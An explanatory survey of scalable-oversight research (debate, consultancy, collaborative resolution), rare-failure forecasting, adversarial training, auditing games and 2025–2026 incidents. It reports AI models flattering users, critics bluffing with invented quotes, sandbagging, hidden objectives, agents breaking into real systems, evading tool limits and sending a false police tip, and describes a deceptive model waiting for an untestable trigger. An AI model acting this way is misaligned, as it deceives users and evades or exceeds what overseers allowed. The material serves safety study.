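Opponents are hard to balance, but debaters may not have to be opponents. Lechner and colleagues construct a problem in which opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, even though each minimizes its worst-case regret. On the same problem, debaters that work together to learn the right answers make at most one mistake. They recommend more research on cooperative training.

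But the comparison assumes that the cooperating debaters both want to reach the truth, which is what the training is meant to achieve. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected this because the judge has no independent way to recognize it. Two models with a shared reward could agree on a consistent set of lies, and neither would gain by exposing the other. Cooperation is safer when something outside the conversation can check the result, such as a program that tests the final answer, though a developer who had such a check for every question would have little need for debate.

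## Debate compared with one-sided and collaborative advice

Researchers can test debate without training models to debate, by telling two existing models to argue for different answers and measuring how often the judge picks the correct answer. Most such experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and often takes questions from the judge.

### Early results and hidden passages

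*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes what researchers had found by 2024. Julian Michael's group in 2023 and Akbir Khan's in 2024 used QuALITY, the reading test from the previous section, but hid the passage from the judge. The debaters could read and quote it. Debate beat consultancy, but its advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too, so some of the advantage had probably come from the debaters finding the relevant quotes.

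A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton tested AI judges on mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks and found smaller gains. *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* reports that in one set of these comparisons debate slightly outperformed consultancy, but only one of four judges did better with debate than unaided.

Hiding a passage from the judge is a convenient way to give the debaters an advantage. But that judge could answer the question after reading a few pages, so they are a poor stand-in for a judge who could read everything and still not understand it.

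### A consultant who is wrong half the time

In most of these studies, the experimenters choose the consultant's answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time. This is meant to match debate, where one of the two sides is always wrong. But the judge hears the case for the right answer in every debate and in only about half of the consultancies. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that when debate does better than this kind of consultancy, it mostly means that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

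A study of COVID-19 claims makes the problem visible. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with skeptical ones. Each judged whether specific claims were true, then discussed them for three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and judged them again. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after consultancy. Splitting the consultancy sessions by whether the consultant was right gives a different picture:

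| What the judge heard | Sessions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 448 | 70% |
| A consultant arguing for the right answer | 218 | 84% |
| A consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 37% |

If people responded to each kind of consultant in the same way, a consultant who was right 70 percent of the time would have left them as accurate as debate did, and a consultant who was right more often would have left them more accurate. Models often exceed that rate. Pallavi Sudhir's team tested open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend, on grade-school math problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer over 90 percent of the time.

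Open consultancy has the opposite flaw. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the model says. With a capable and honest model it scores extremely well, even though it involves no oversight at all, and a lying model would be believed just as readily. They therefore propose measuring how much an agent gains by arguing for the truth:

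$$\text{score difference}=\log p_{\text{true}}-\log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the agent argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the agent argues for that one. OpenTrust scores zero because both probabilities are 1.

This calculation can be done roughly for the COVID-19 results by using the share of judges who ended up on the agent's side instead of probabilities. Consultants persuaded 84 percent of judges when they argued for the truth and 63 percent when they argued for a falsehood, a difference of 0.29 in natural logarithms. For debaters the shares were 70 and 30 percent, a difference of 0.85. So although random consultancy is a weak baseline for accuracy, the experiment suggests that an agent gains much less by lying in a debate.

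The benefit in that study also varied with people's views. Debate led consultancy by 15.2 points among people with mainstream views. Its 4.7-point lead among skeptics could be due to chance. Much of the lead in the mainstream group came from people keeping correct answers. They abandoned a correct answer in 8.6 percent of debates, compared with 22.9 percent of consultancies.

When an advisor is usually right, people find it hard to do better than they would by copying its answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and a chatbot to consult. They told participants that the chatbot was right most of the time, and its answer was correct on three of each person's four questions. Participants' accuracy rose from 55 percent to 71 percent, still below the 75 percent they would have scored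 by accepting every chatbot answer.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which resembles a one-turn debate. They scored 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, but the overall benefit was not significant. The arguments did help when the chatbot was wrong, which is the kind of error oversight is meant to catch.

### People gained more than AI judges

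*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without hiding a source text. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

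Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after consultancy, in which the consultant was again assigned either side. The debate group started ten points lower and below chance, so its 16-point gain probably overstates debate's advantage. The final scores differ by nine points, a modest gap for experiments that averaged about 100 people each. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that improvement, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was far from statistically significant.

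The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop just short of statistical significance. These models knew far more about the topics than the human judges did, so arguments had less room to improve their accuracy and more room to reduce it. The contrast with the human judges may therefore reflect prior knowledge as much as any difference between people and machines.

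Groups of human judges did better still, with a weighted vote raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. No method of combining AI judges significantly improved on their answers before the debate, even with more judges.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, so no model had to defend an answer it judged wrong. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or to a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A second model, the critic, then said whether it agreed and why. Each model gave one more response, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended the same solution without a critic. The judge could see the whole problem and solution in both versions.

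They scored the judge's verdicts with macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. This penalizes a judge that approves everything. If 70 percent of solutions are correct, such a judge is right 70 percent of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41 because it never identifies an incorrect one.

The last two columns below give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it worked through the problem itself instead of just summarizing what the other models had said:

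| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
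| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, because consultancy then worked better.

Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more correct ones. This matters if the verdicts are used as rewards, because approving a wrong solution teaches a model to produce more like it.

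Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show whether meeting only one would be enough. The three successful pairings were also the most capable ones, and with only five pairings, it is possible that better models simply debate better.

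Removing the second round of speeches made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the second round in 94 to 99 percent of cases.

### A contest or a second opinion

In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 finished within three points of the critic's. The critic had been more accurate than the judge, and the judge mostly adopted its answers. That doesn't require a contest, and in this setup the critic was free to agree with the proposer and received no reward for winning.

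The researchers presented related work in *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter wrote that the setup sounded less like adversarial debate than like a "scaffolded grader", meaning a grader with some extra steps around it. The person who replied agreed that it was not adversarial.

More advice alone doesn't explain the result either. In the first Qwen pairing, Elasky and colleagues replaced the single consultant with two independent ones, and the judge did not improve significantly. A second consultant defends a solution rather than looking for mistakes in one, as a critic would. The benefit seems to come from an independent check, which a developer can get with less compute than a debate by having one model answer, another write a single critique, and a judge decide.

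The original case for debate rests instead on the idea that opposed incentives make honesty the best strategy. These experiments don't test that idea, because the critics already tended to be honest. In this setup, a critic aiming to get the proposer's bad solution accepted could agree with it without penalty.

A judge can also check a model's claims without a second model. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a protocol in which a person questions one model and accepts its claim only after enough checks have passed. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model answers. For instance, someone reviewing a conference schedule can pick speaker and room requirements at random and compare them with fixed records. The protocol limits the risk from a dishonest model, but only for claims that break down into checks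 a person can carry out. This excludes the obfuscated arguments that cause problems in debate.

### Models that settle their own disagreement

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, remove the contest altogether. They borrow from human mediation, where a mediator helps the parties reach agreement instead of choosing a winner. Two models, here called consultants, answer a question independently. If they disagree, they go through up to five turns:

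1. Each consultant reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the particular premise or step that the disagreement depends on.
2. Each reconsiders how confident it is, then keeps its own answer or adopts the other's.
3. Each writes a new argument.
4. The conversation stops if both now give the same answer.

A weaker judge then reads the conversation and gives a final answer. In the debate version, neither consultant may change its answer, so the judge always has to decide between them.

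Jiang and colleagues offer a theorem that collaboration beats debate when the judge is weak enough. It assumes that at least one of the two starting answers is right, that the judge nearly always accepts an answer both consultants agree on, and that a judge with no ability of its own picks between two competing answers at random. Leaving out small errors by the judge, its accuracy after collaboration is

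$$P(\text{agree on the truth})+q\,P(\text{still disagree})$$

where $q$ is the judge's chance of picking the right answer when the consultants disagree. In a debate they always disagree, so accuracy is just $q$. If $q$ is the same in both protocols, collaboration does better whenever the answers the consultants agree on are right more often than $q$. For a judge who can only guess, that means more than half the time.

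The theorem's proof is an attempt to derive this from the consultants' calibration, meaning how well their confidence matches what happens. Here $\beta$ is the average squared difference between a consultant's confidence in the true answer and its choice, which counts as 1 if it chooses that answer and 0 if not. According to the proof, a consultant ends up wrong with probability at most $4\beta$. Both consultants would then be right with probability at least $1-8\beta$, which exceeds one half if $\beta$ is below 1/16.

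This step has a gap because the theorem must also assume that the consultant's beliefs are usually correct. A low $\beta$ shows only that the consultant acts on its beliefs. A consultant that is certain of the wrong answer has zero confidence in the true one, so if it chooses the wrong answer, its $\beta$ is zero even though it is wrong every time.

The experiments could not have met the threshold anyway. Jiang and colleagues recorded confidence as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so even a consultant that was always right and always highly confident would have scored exactly 0.0625. The measured scores ranged from 0.068 to 0.549. Whether collaboration works therefore has to be judged from the data.

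### How much the conversation adds

Jiang and colleagues used two small models as judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and expert-level multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept the 620 cases in which the two consultants disagreed and exactly one was right. In "independent advice", each consultant argued for its own answer without seeing the other's arguments, and the judge read both.

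| What determined the answer | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge after debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge after independent advice | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after collaboration | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The better consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

The paper's main result is that collaboration beat debate by 12.9 points on average and in 10 of 12 comparisons. But debate was a weak baseline. Exactly one of the two answers was right, so a judge choosing at random would have scored 50 percent. Debate also made the judge less accurate than independent advice did in 8 of the 12 comparisons.

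Collaboration beats independent advice by only 5.1 points on average, and all of that gain comes from the second pair of models. Accepting the better consultant's first answer, with no conversation or judge, would have worked even better on average. A user would have to know which consultant was better, though in these tests it was the same one on all three sets of questions.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed very little. The consultants agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge adopted the agreed answer in 363 of 365 cases with one pair and all 242 with the other. The 62.1 percent therefore roughly measures how often the two consultants settled on the right answer through discussion.

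The Jiang and colleagues data also show how the consultants got there. The paper reports how often each model kept or changed a right or wrong answer, from which one can work out how often it switched in each situation:

| Consultant | Switched when it was right | Switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

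A consultant that follows the evidence should change its answer much more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Kimi K2 did, and GLM-4.6 did to some extent. GPT-4o changed its answer nearly every time, right or wrong, and Claude was only slightly more selective. Collaboration beat the better consultant's first answer only for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, which is consistent with this pattern.

The first pair did worst on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude alone answered 63.6 percent of the disputed questions correctly. Judges scored about 57 percent with independent advice, but about 38 percent after the two models collaborated. The models had settled on the wrong answer more often than the right one.

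A second experiment is more favorable to collaboration. Jiang and colleagues removed questions at random until each consultant was right about half the time, so always trusting the same consultant would score about 50 percent. Averaged over the 12 comparisons, collaboration scored 58.8 percent and debate 42.4 percent. The consultants must have exchanged some useful information, because agreement alone could not have raised the score above 50 percent. The paper doesn't report how independent advice scored on these questions, so it isn't clear how much of the gain required a conversation.

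### False consensus

Jiang and colleagues assume that consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They warn of "agreement traps", in which the models settle on a wrong answer and people accept it because the models agree. Carro and colleagues saw something similar among AI judges that discussed a debate before voting. When all the judges in a group were the same model, those in the minority abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in groups of different models, which is a reason to choose consultants from different developers.

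According to Jiang and colleagues, a dishonest model would harm debate and collaboration about equally. That seems to understate the harm to collaboration. If a dishonest consultant persuades the other, the judge sees two models agreeing and almost always accepts their answer. In a debate, the honest model has to keep objecting, so the judge at least learns that the answer is disputed. This helps only if the judge can use the objection, and in these experiments the judges mostly couldn't.

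With GPT-4o and Claude as the consultants, stronger judges did better with debate than with collaboration. Debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger judges, while collaboration led by 6.3 points for the weakest judge on each set of questions. The formula above predicts this, because a better judge has a higher $q$ while the consultants' agreements stay equally reliable. Jiang and colleagues left out the other pair because its judges hardly differed in ability, so the evidence for this trend comes from one pair of consultants.

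A developer choosing between these protocols therefore has to decide how far to trust the advisors and what the judge can follow. Collaboration makes sense when the advisors are honest, change their minds mainly when they are wrong, and know far more than the judge. If one advisor is clearly better than the other, accepting its answer may work just as well. Debate is better when an advisor might be lying and the judge can check specific objections. It is also better when the judge can't see the decisive evidence, because each side then has a reason to reveal what the other leaves out. If the judge can follow objections and an honest, more capable critic is available, a single critique probably gives most of the benefit.

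### Training changes the answer

All of these experiments tested advice from models that had already been trained. Debate was meant as a training method, and training a model on the judge's verdicts can lead it to arguments that no experimenter thought to ask for.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on QuALITY with a multi-turn version of direct preference optimization. They hid the story from the judge and trained it to report well-calibrated probabilities. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains that the AI judge in earlier work believed consultants about 90 percent of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it had to. Even with the new judge, debate was the only protocol in which the judge became significantly more accurate as the models became more skilled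 at persuasion.

This result is encouraging, but the debaters in that experiment had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so it measured only whether debate helps the judge. Later experiments measure whether training makes a model give better answers, which is the main question.

In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used a substitute for training that takes less compute, in which a model writes several replies and keeps the one that does best in the debate. According to Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic added little. This agrees with the evidence that an independent check helps when a model is in use.

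Training gave a different result. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, where debate kept a solver from learning to fool a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues also tried critics that did not learn. In these preliminary runs, the solver did no better than with no critic. A fixed critic can usefully check a finished model's answers, but a solver in training can learn what the critic misses, as the student in the distillation experiment did with its frozen discriminator. So the contest may matter most during training, an effect that the use-time experiments can't measure.

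Rebuttals are another case where use-time results may mislead. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff, for example by inventing quotes from the solver's answer. Letting the solver rebut the critic made the judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy nearly to the level it had reached with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. With the stronger judge, a rebuttal did not help, similar to what Elasky and colleagues found.

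Rewards also overrode instructions. Kenton and colleagues told some solvers to give wrong answers, but training made them ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. The researchers also told the critic to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did, because raising minor objections earned more reward.

A critic with better incentives might still struggle to help if it can't convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train one critic to say whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded another for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

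## Whether the adversary finds the failures that matter

Kenton and colleagues could count their solver's mistakes because they knew the right answer to every problem. A chatbot's developers have no list of its failures, so they often train an attacker to look for them. The attacker learns to find whatever earns it a reward. Self-RedTeam mostly rewards it for drawing out replies that the WildGuard classifier labels as harmful and refusals of harmless requests. But the harm a reply does in use depends on who receives it, what that person does next and how often it happens.

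An attacker can find harmless failures and miss harmful ones. It can earn full reward for an unreadable string of characters that no ordinary user would type. A reply that encourages a user's rash decision may contain nothing that a classifier for harmful content would flag.

### What random tests can detect

Some failures are hard to find simply because they are rare. Suppose a chatbot fails on average once in a million queries, and its developer runs 100,000 random tests. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

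$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx 9.5\%$$

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a chatbot fails once in a million uses, its developer will probably see no failures in testing, but it would fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

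A set of tests with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate were above roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, the developer would have had at least a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure.

| Random tests | Chance of catching a one-in-a-million failure | Highest plausible failure rate if every test passes | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
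| 100,000 | 9.5% | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |

Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, asks how likely a model is to fail at least once in use after passing every test. If all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, the answer for $n$ tests and $m$ uses is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

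After 100,000 tests without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 uses is about 1 percent. Over the next 100,000 uses it is 50 percent, and over a billion it is 99.99 percent. These figures rest on a pessimistic starting assumption, since developers usually have some reason to expect failures to be rare. But random testing alone gives strong assurance only when there are many more tests than uses, and a popular chatbot is used far more often than it is tested.

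All of this also assumes that the tests resemble real use. *Deployment Simulation* (Williams et al., 2026) is meant to ensure this by testing models in conversations like those they will have with users. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this method still has too little statistical resolution for sufficiently rare behaviors.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

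An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. Jones and colleagues learn more from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, or how often the model would misbehave if it answered the query many times. Two jailbreaks may both fail on the first try, even though one would work once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion.

Their method takes the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and extrapolates from them to the worst query in a much larger set. It relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. If $p$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

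$$\log\frac1n \approx a\,\big(-\log(-\log p)\big)+b$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from fitting a line to the ten queries. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of $p$ by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst in 1,000 has one of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it falls to 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, which are probabilities of 0.2 and 1.7 percent.

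Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models by asking for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 percent were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a factor of a thousand or more. The method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten, underestimated it 72 percent of the time.

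They also forecast the chance that at least one query in a large set succeeds when the model answers each query once. This chance can be high even if no single query works reliably, so a persistent attacker doesn't need to find a good jailbreak. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, because checking them against billions of queries would have cost too much. They also assumed that the test queries came from the same population as the later ones, and that attackers did not adapt to the model. Such a forecast can show that a known type of request will eventually succeed, but it can't predict one that isn't in the test set.

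### Searching on purpose

A directed search optimizes for failures, so it can find in an hour what random tests would take years to hit. Jones and colleagues warn that it can also find failures too rare to ever occur in practice, and that it can miss common ones if it gets stuck or searches the wrong kind of input.

Forecasts can help guide the search for failures. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many attacks from a small model or fewer from a larger one. The forecasts were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing whichever option won more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

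*PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods meant to avoid unrealistic failures. The aim is to build a sampler that produces only transcripts with the unwanted behavior, such as profanity or a sudden switch of language, in the same proportions as the original model would. No training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until it has some real examples of the behavior and then fine-tunes a copy of the model on them. That baseline works only if the failure first turns up by chance, and for a behavior that occurs once in a billion transcripts, each example would take about a billion samples.

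### Redwood's attempt at high reliability

The best-known early test of adversarial training for rare, serious failures is *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), from the nonprofit Redwood Research. The goal was to avoid even a single catastrophic failure in use. The researchers chose a story continuation in which someone gets hurt as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model proposed continuations, and a classifier had to block every one that described an injury.

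The researchers attacked the classifier in three ways. People wrote passages by hand, trying to describe injuries the classifier would miss, a program paraphrased passages that had already fooled it, and people rewrote passages using a software tool. After each round, the researchers trained the classifier on the examples that had fooled it.

Before adversarial training, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a new failure by hand and 13 minutes with the tool. Afterward, they took 44 minutes by hand and 26 with the tool. The training made the classifier harder to fool without making it perform worse on ordinary text. But it fell short of the goal of no failures, since a contractor with the tool could still find about two an hour.

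Redwood later added a note to its summary of the project, saying that the tone had been "overly positive" given the "somewhat weak results". BlueDot Impact's audio version of *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial Training* repeats the note. Redwood's criticism seems fair, but the time an attacker needs, like the attackers' computing budget in the Go experiments, is a more useful measure than success on a fixed set of attacks.

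### Defenses that passed their own tests

Many later defenses for language models did well against the attacks their developers tried. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that many academic evaluations use attacks that don't adapt to the defense.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Milad Nasr and colleagues, tested a range of published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks tuned to each defense. The attacks got past most of the defenses with high success rates, though most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never worked. The low success rates in those papers were due as much to weak attacks as to strong defenses.

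*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had set out the rules for such a test seven years earlier, for image classifiers. The tester designs the attack only after the defense is final, and if the developer changes the defense, the tester has to design a new attack. The paper also recommends trying several attacks and counting an input as safe only if it survives all of them. If one attack fools the model on half of the inputs and another fools it on the other half, each succeeds only 50 percent of the time, but an attacker who can use both succeeds every time.

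An adaptive attack measures what a skilled, motivated attacker could do. It is much weaker evidence of what happens to ordinary users, most of whom aren't attacking the model.

### Auditing games

Another difficulty is that nobody knows how many failures a search has missed. Researchers address this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden problem and other groups, who don't know what it is, try to find it.

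In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of doing whatever it had learned that reward models rate highly, even when this didn't help the user. Four teams investigated the model. The three teams that could inspect its parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read replies, as an outside user could, and did not find it.

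*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied a flaw that was harder to find. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. A red team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and a blue team could not reliably work out which. Reading the models' answers didn't help, because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model convincingly. Training each model briefly on correct answers made the sandbagging models show their full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest ones too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

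| Game | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | Parameters and training data | 3 of 3 teams found it |
| Hidden objective | Prompts and replies only | 0 of 1 team found it |
| Sandbagging | Prompts and replies only | Imitation of a weaker model defeated the auditors |
| Sandbagging | Further training of the model | Restored hidden ability, but with false alarms |

These results support giving auditors more than chat access, although the second row includes only one team, and lack of skill or bad luck could explain its failure. The teams also had an advantage over developers because they knew someone had probably planted something. An attacker language model like the one in Self-RedTeam works only with prompts and replies, and auditors with that type of access did worst in both games.

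### Failures that no attacker was looking for

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a brief problem reached many of them.

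OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

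This failure was common enough that scoring a few hundred ordinary conversations for sycophancy would probably have revealed it. A better attacker would not have helped much, because OpenAI's safety evaluations concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, and these users weren't malicious. The user trial was poorly suited to revealing the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause it. An attacker rewarded for drawing out flattery might have caught the problem, but someone would first have had to decide that flattery counted as a failure.

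OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests and says it will block a launch because of testers' impressions even when the numbers look good. The second change matters more, since the next failure will probably also be one that no test covers.

Several failures came to light in 2026 when AI agents acted on real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute found similar behavior in a test where it deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs,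 Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Both sets of tests ran without the security safeguards that released models have.

This failure was not rare either, at nine in 43, or 21 percent. It appeared as soon as the model had a difficult task and a way to reach the outside world. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to two tendencies, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both in the reports that accompany its models. Earlier testing had found the tendencies but had not shown how far the model would act on them once it had real access.

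Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) adds less serious cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Loupia's *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (2026) reports that in one test Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that nobody noticed for two months. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

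None of these cases required a hostile prompt, so an attacker assigned to write hostile prompts was testing the wrong inputs. Anthropic learned about many of the actions only by searching records afterward.

That kind of search can miss things too. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins, but the scan had missed a group of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth. A second scan covered 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those and found the same four cases and nothing else as severe. This is far more data than any team of people could read, but the result depends on how well a model can recognize misbehavior by models much like itself.

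### What an outside reviewer made of the evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere. For context-dependent misalignment, which appears in some situations but not others, the report claims only that the expected harm is low. It lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

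METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

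Their review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, not on tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the problem is wider, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. If so, a more thorough review might not have reached a much firmer conclusion.

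### Inputs that nobody can construct

In an extreme form of context-dependent misalignment, no attacker who has to produce an actual input can trigger the failure. Hubinger describes a model that has learned a goal its developers did not intend and behaves well during training so that training won't change the goal. Such a model benefits from misbehaving only when it is sure that training is over, so it needs a sign that no tester can fake before it misbehaves.

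Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind debate, suggested using the factors of RSA-2048, the 617-digit number from the section on debate, as the trigger. Nobody has published them, so a model that misbehaves only when its input contains two large numbers whose product is RSA-2048 will pass every test. The model can easily check for the trigger by multiplying the two numbers, but an attacker would have to factor RSA-2048 to find it. If someone publishes the factors, they will spread across the internet and into the model's inputs, and the model will start to misbehave.

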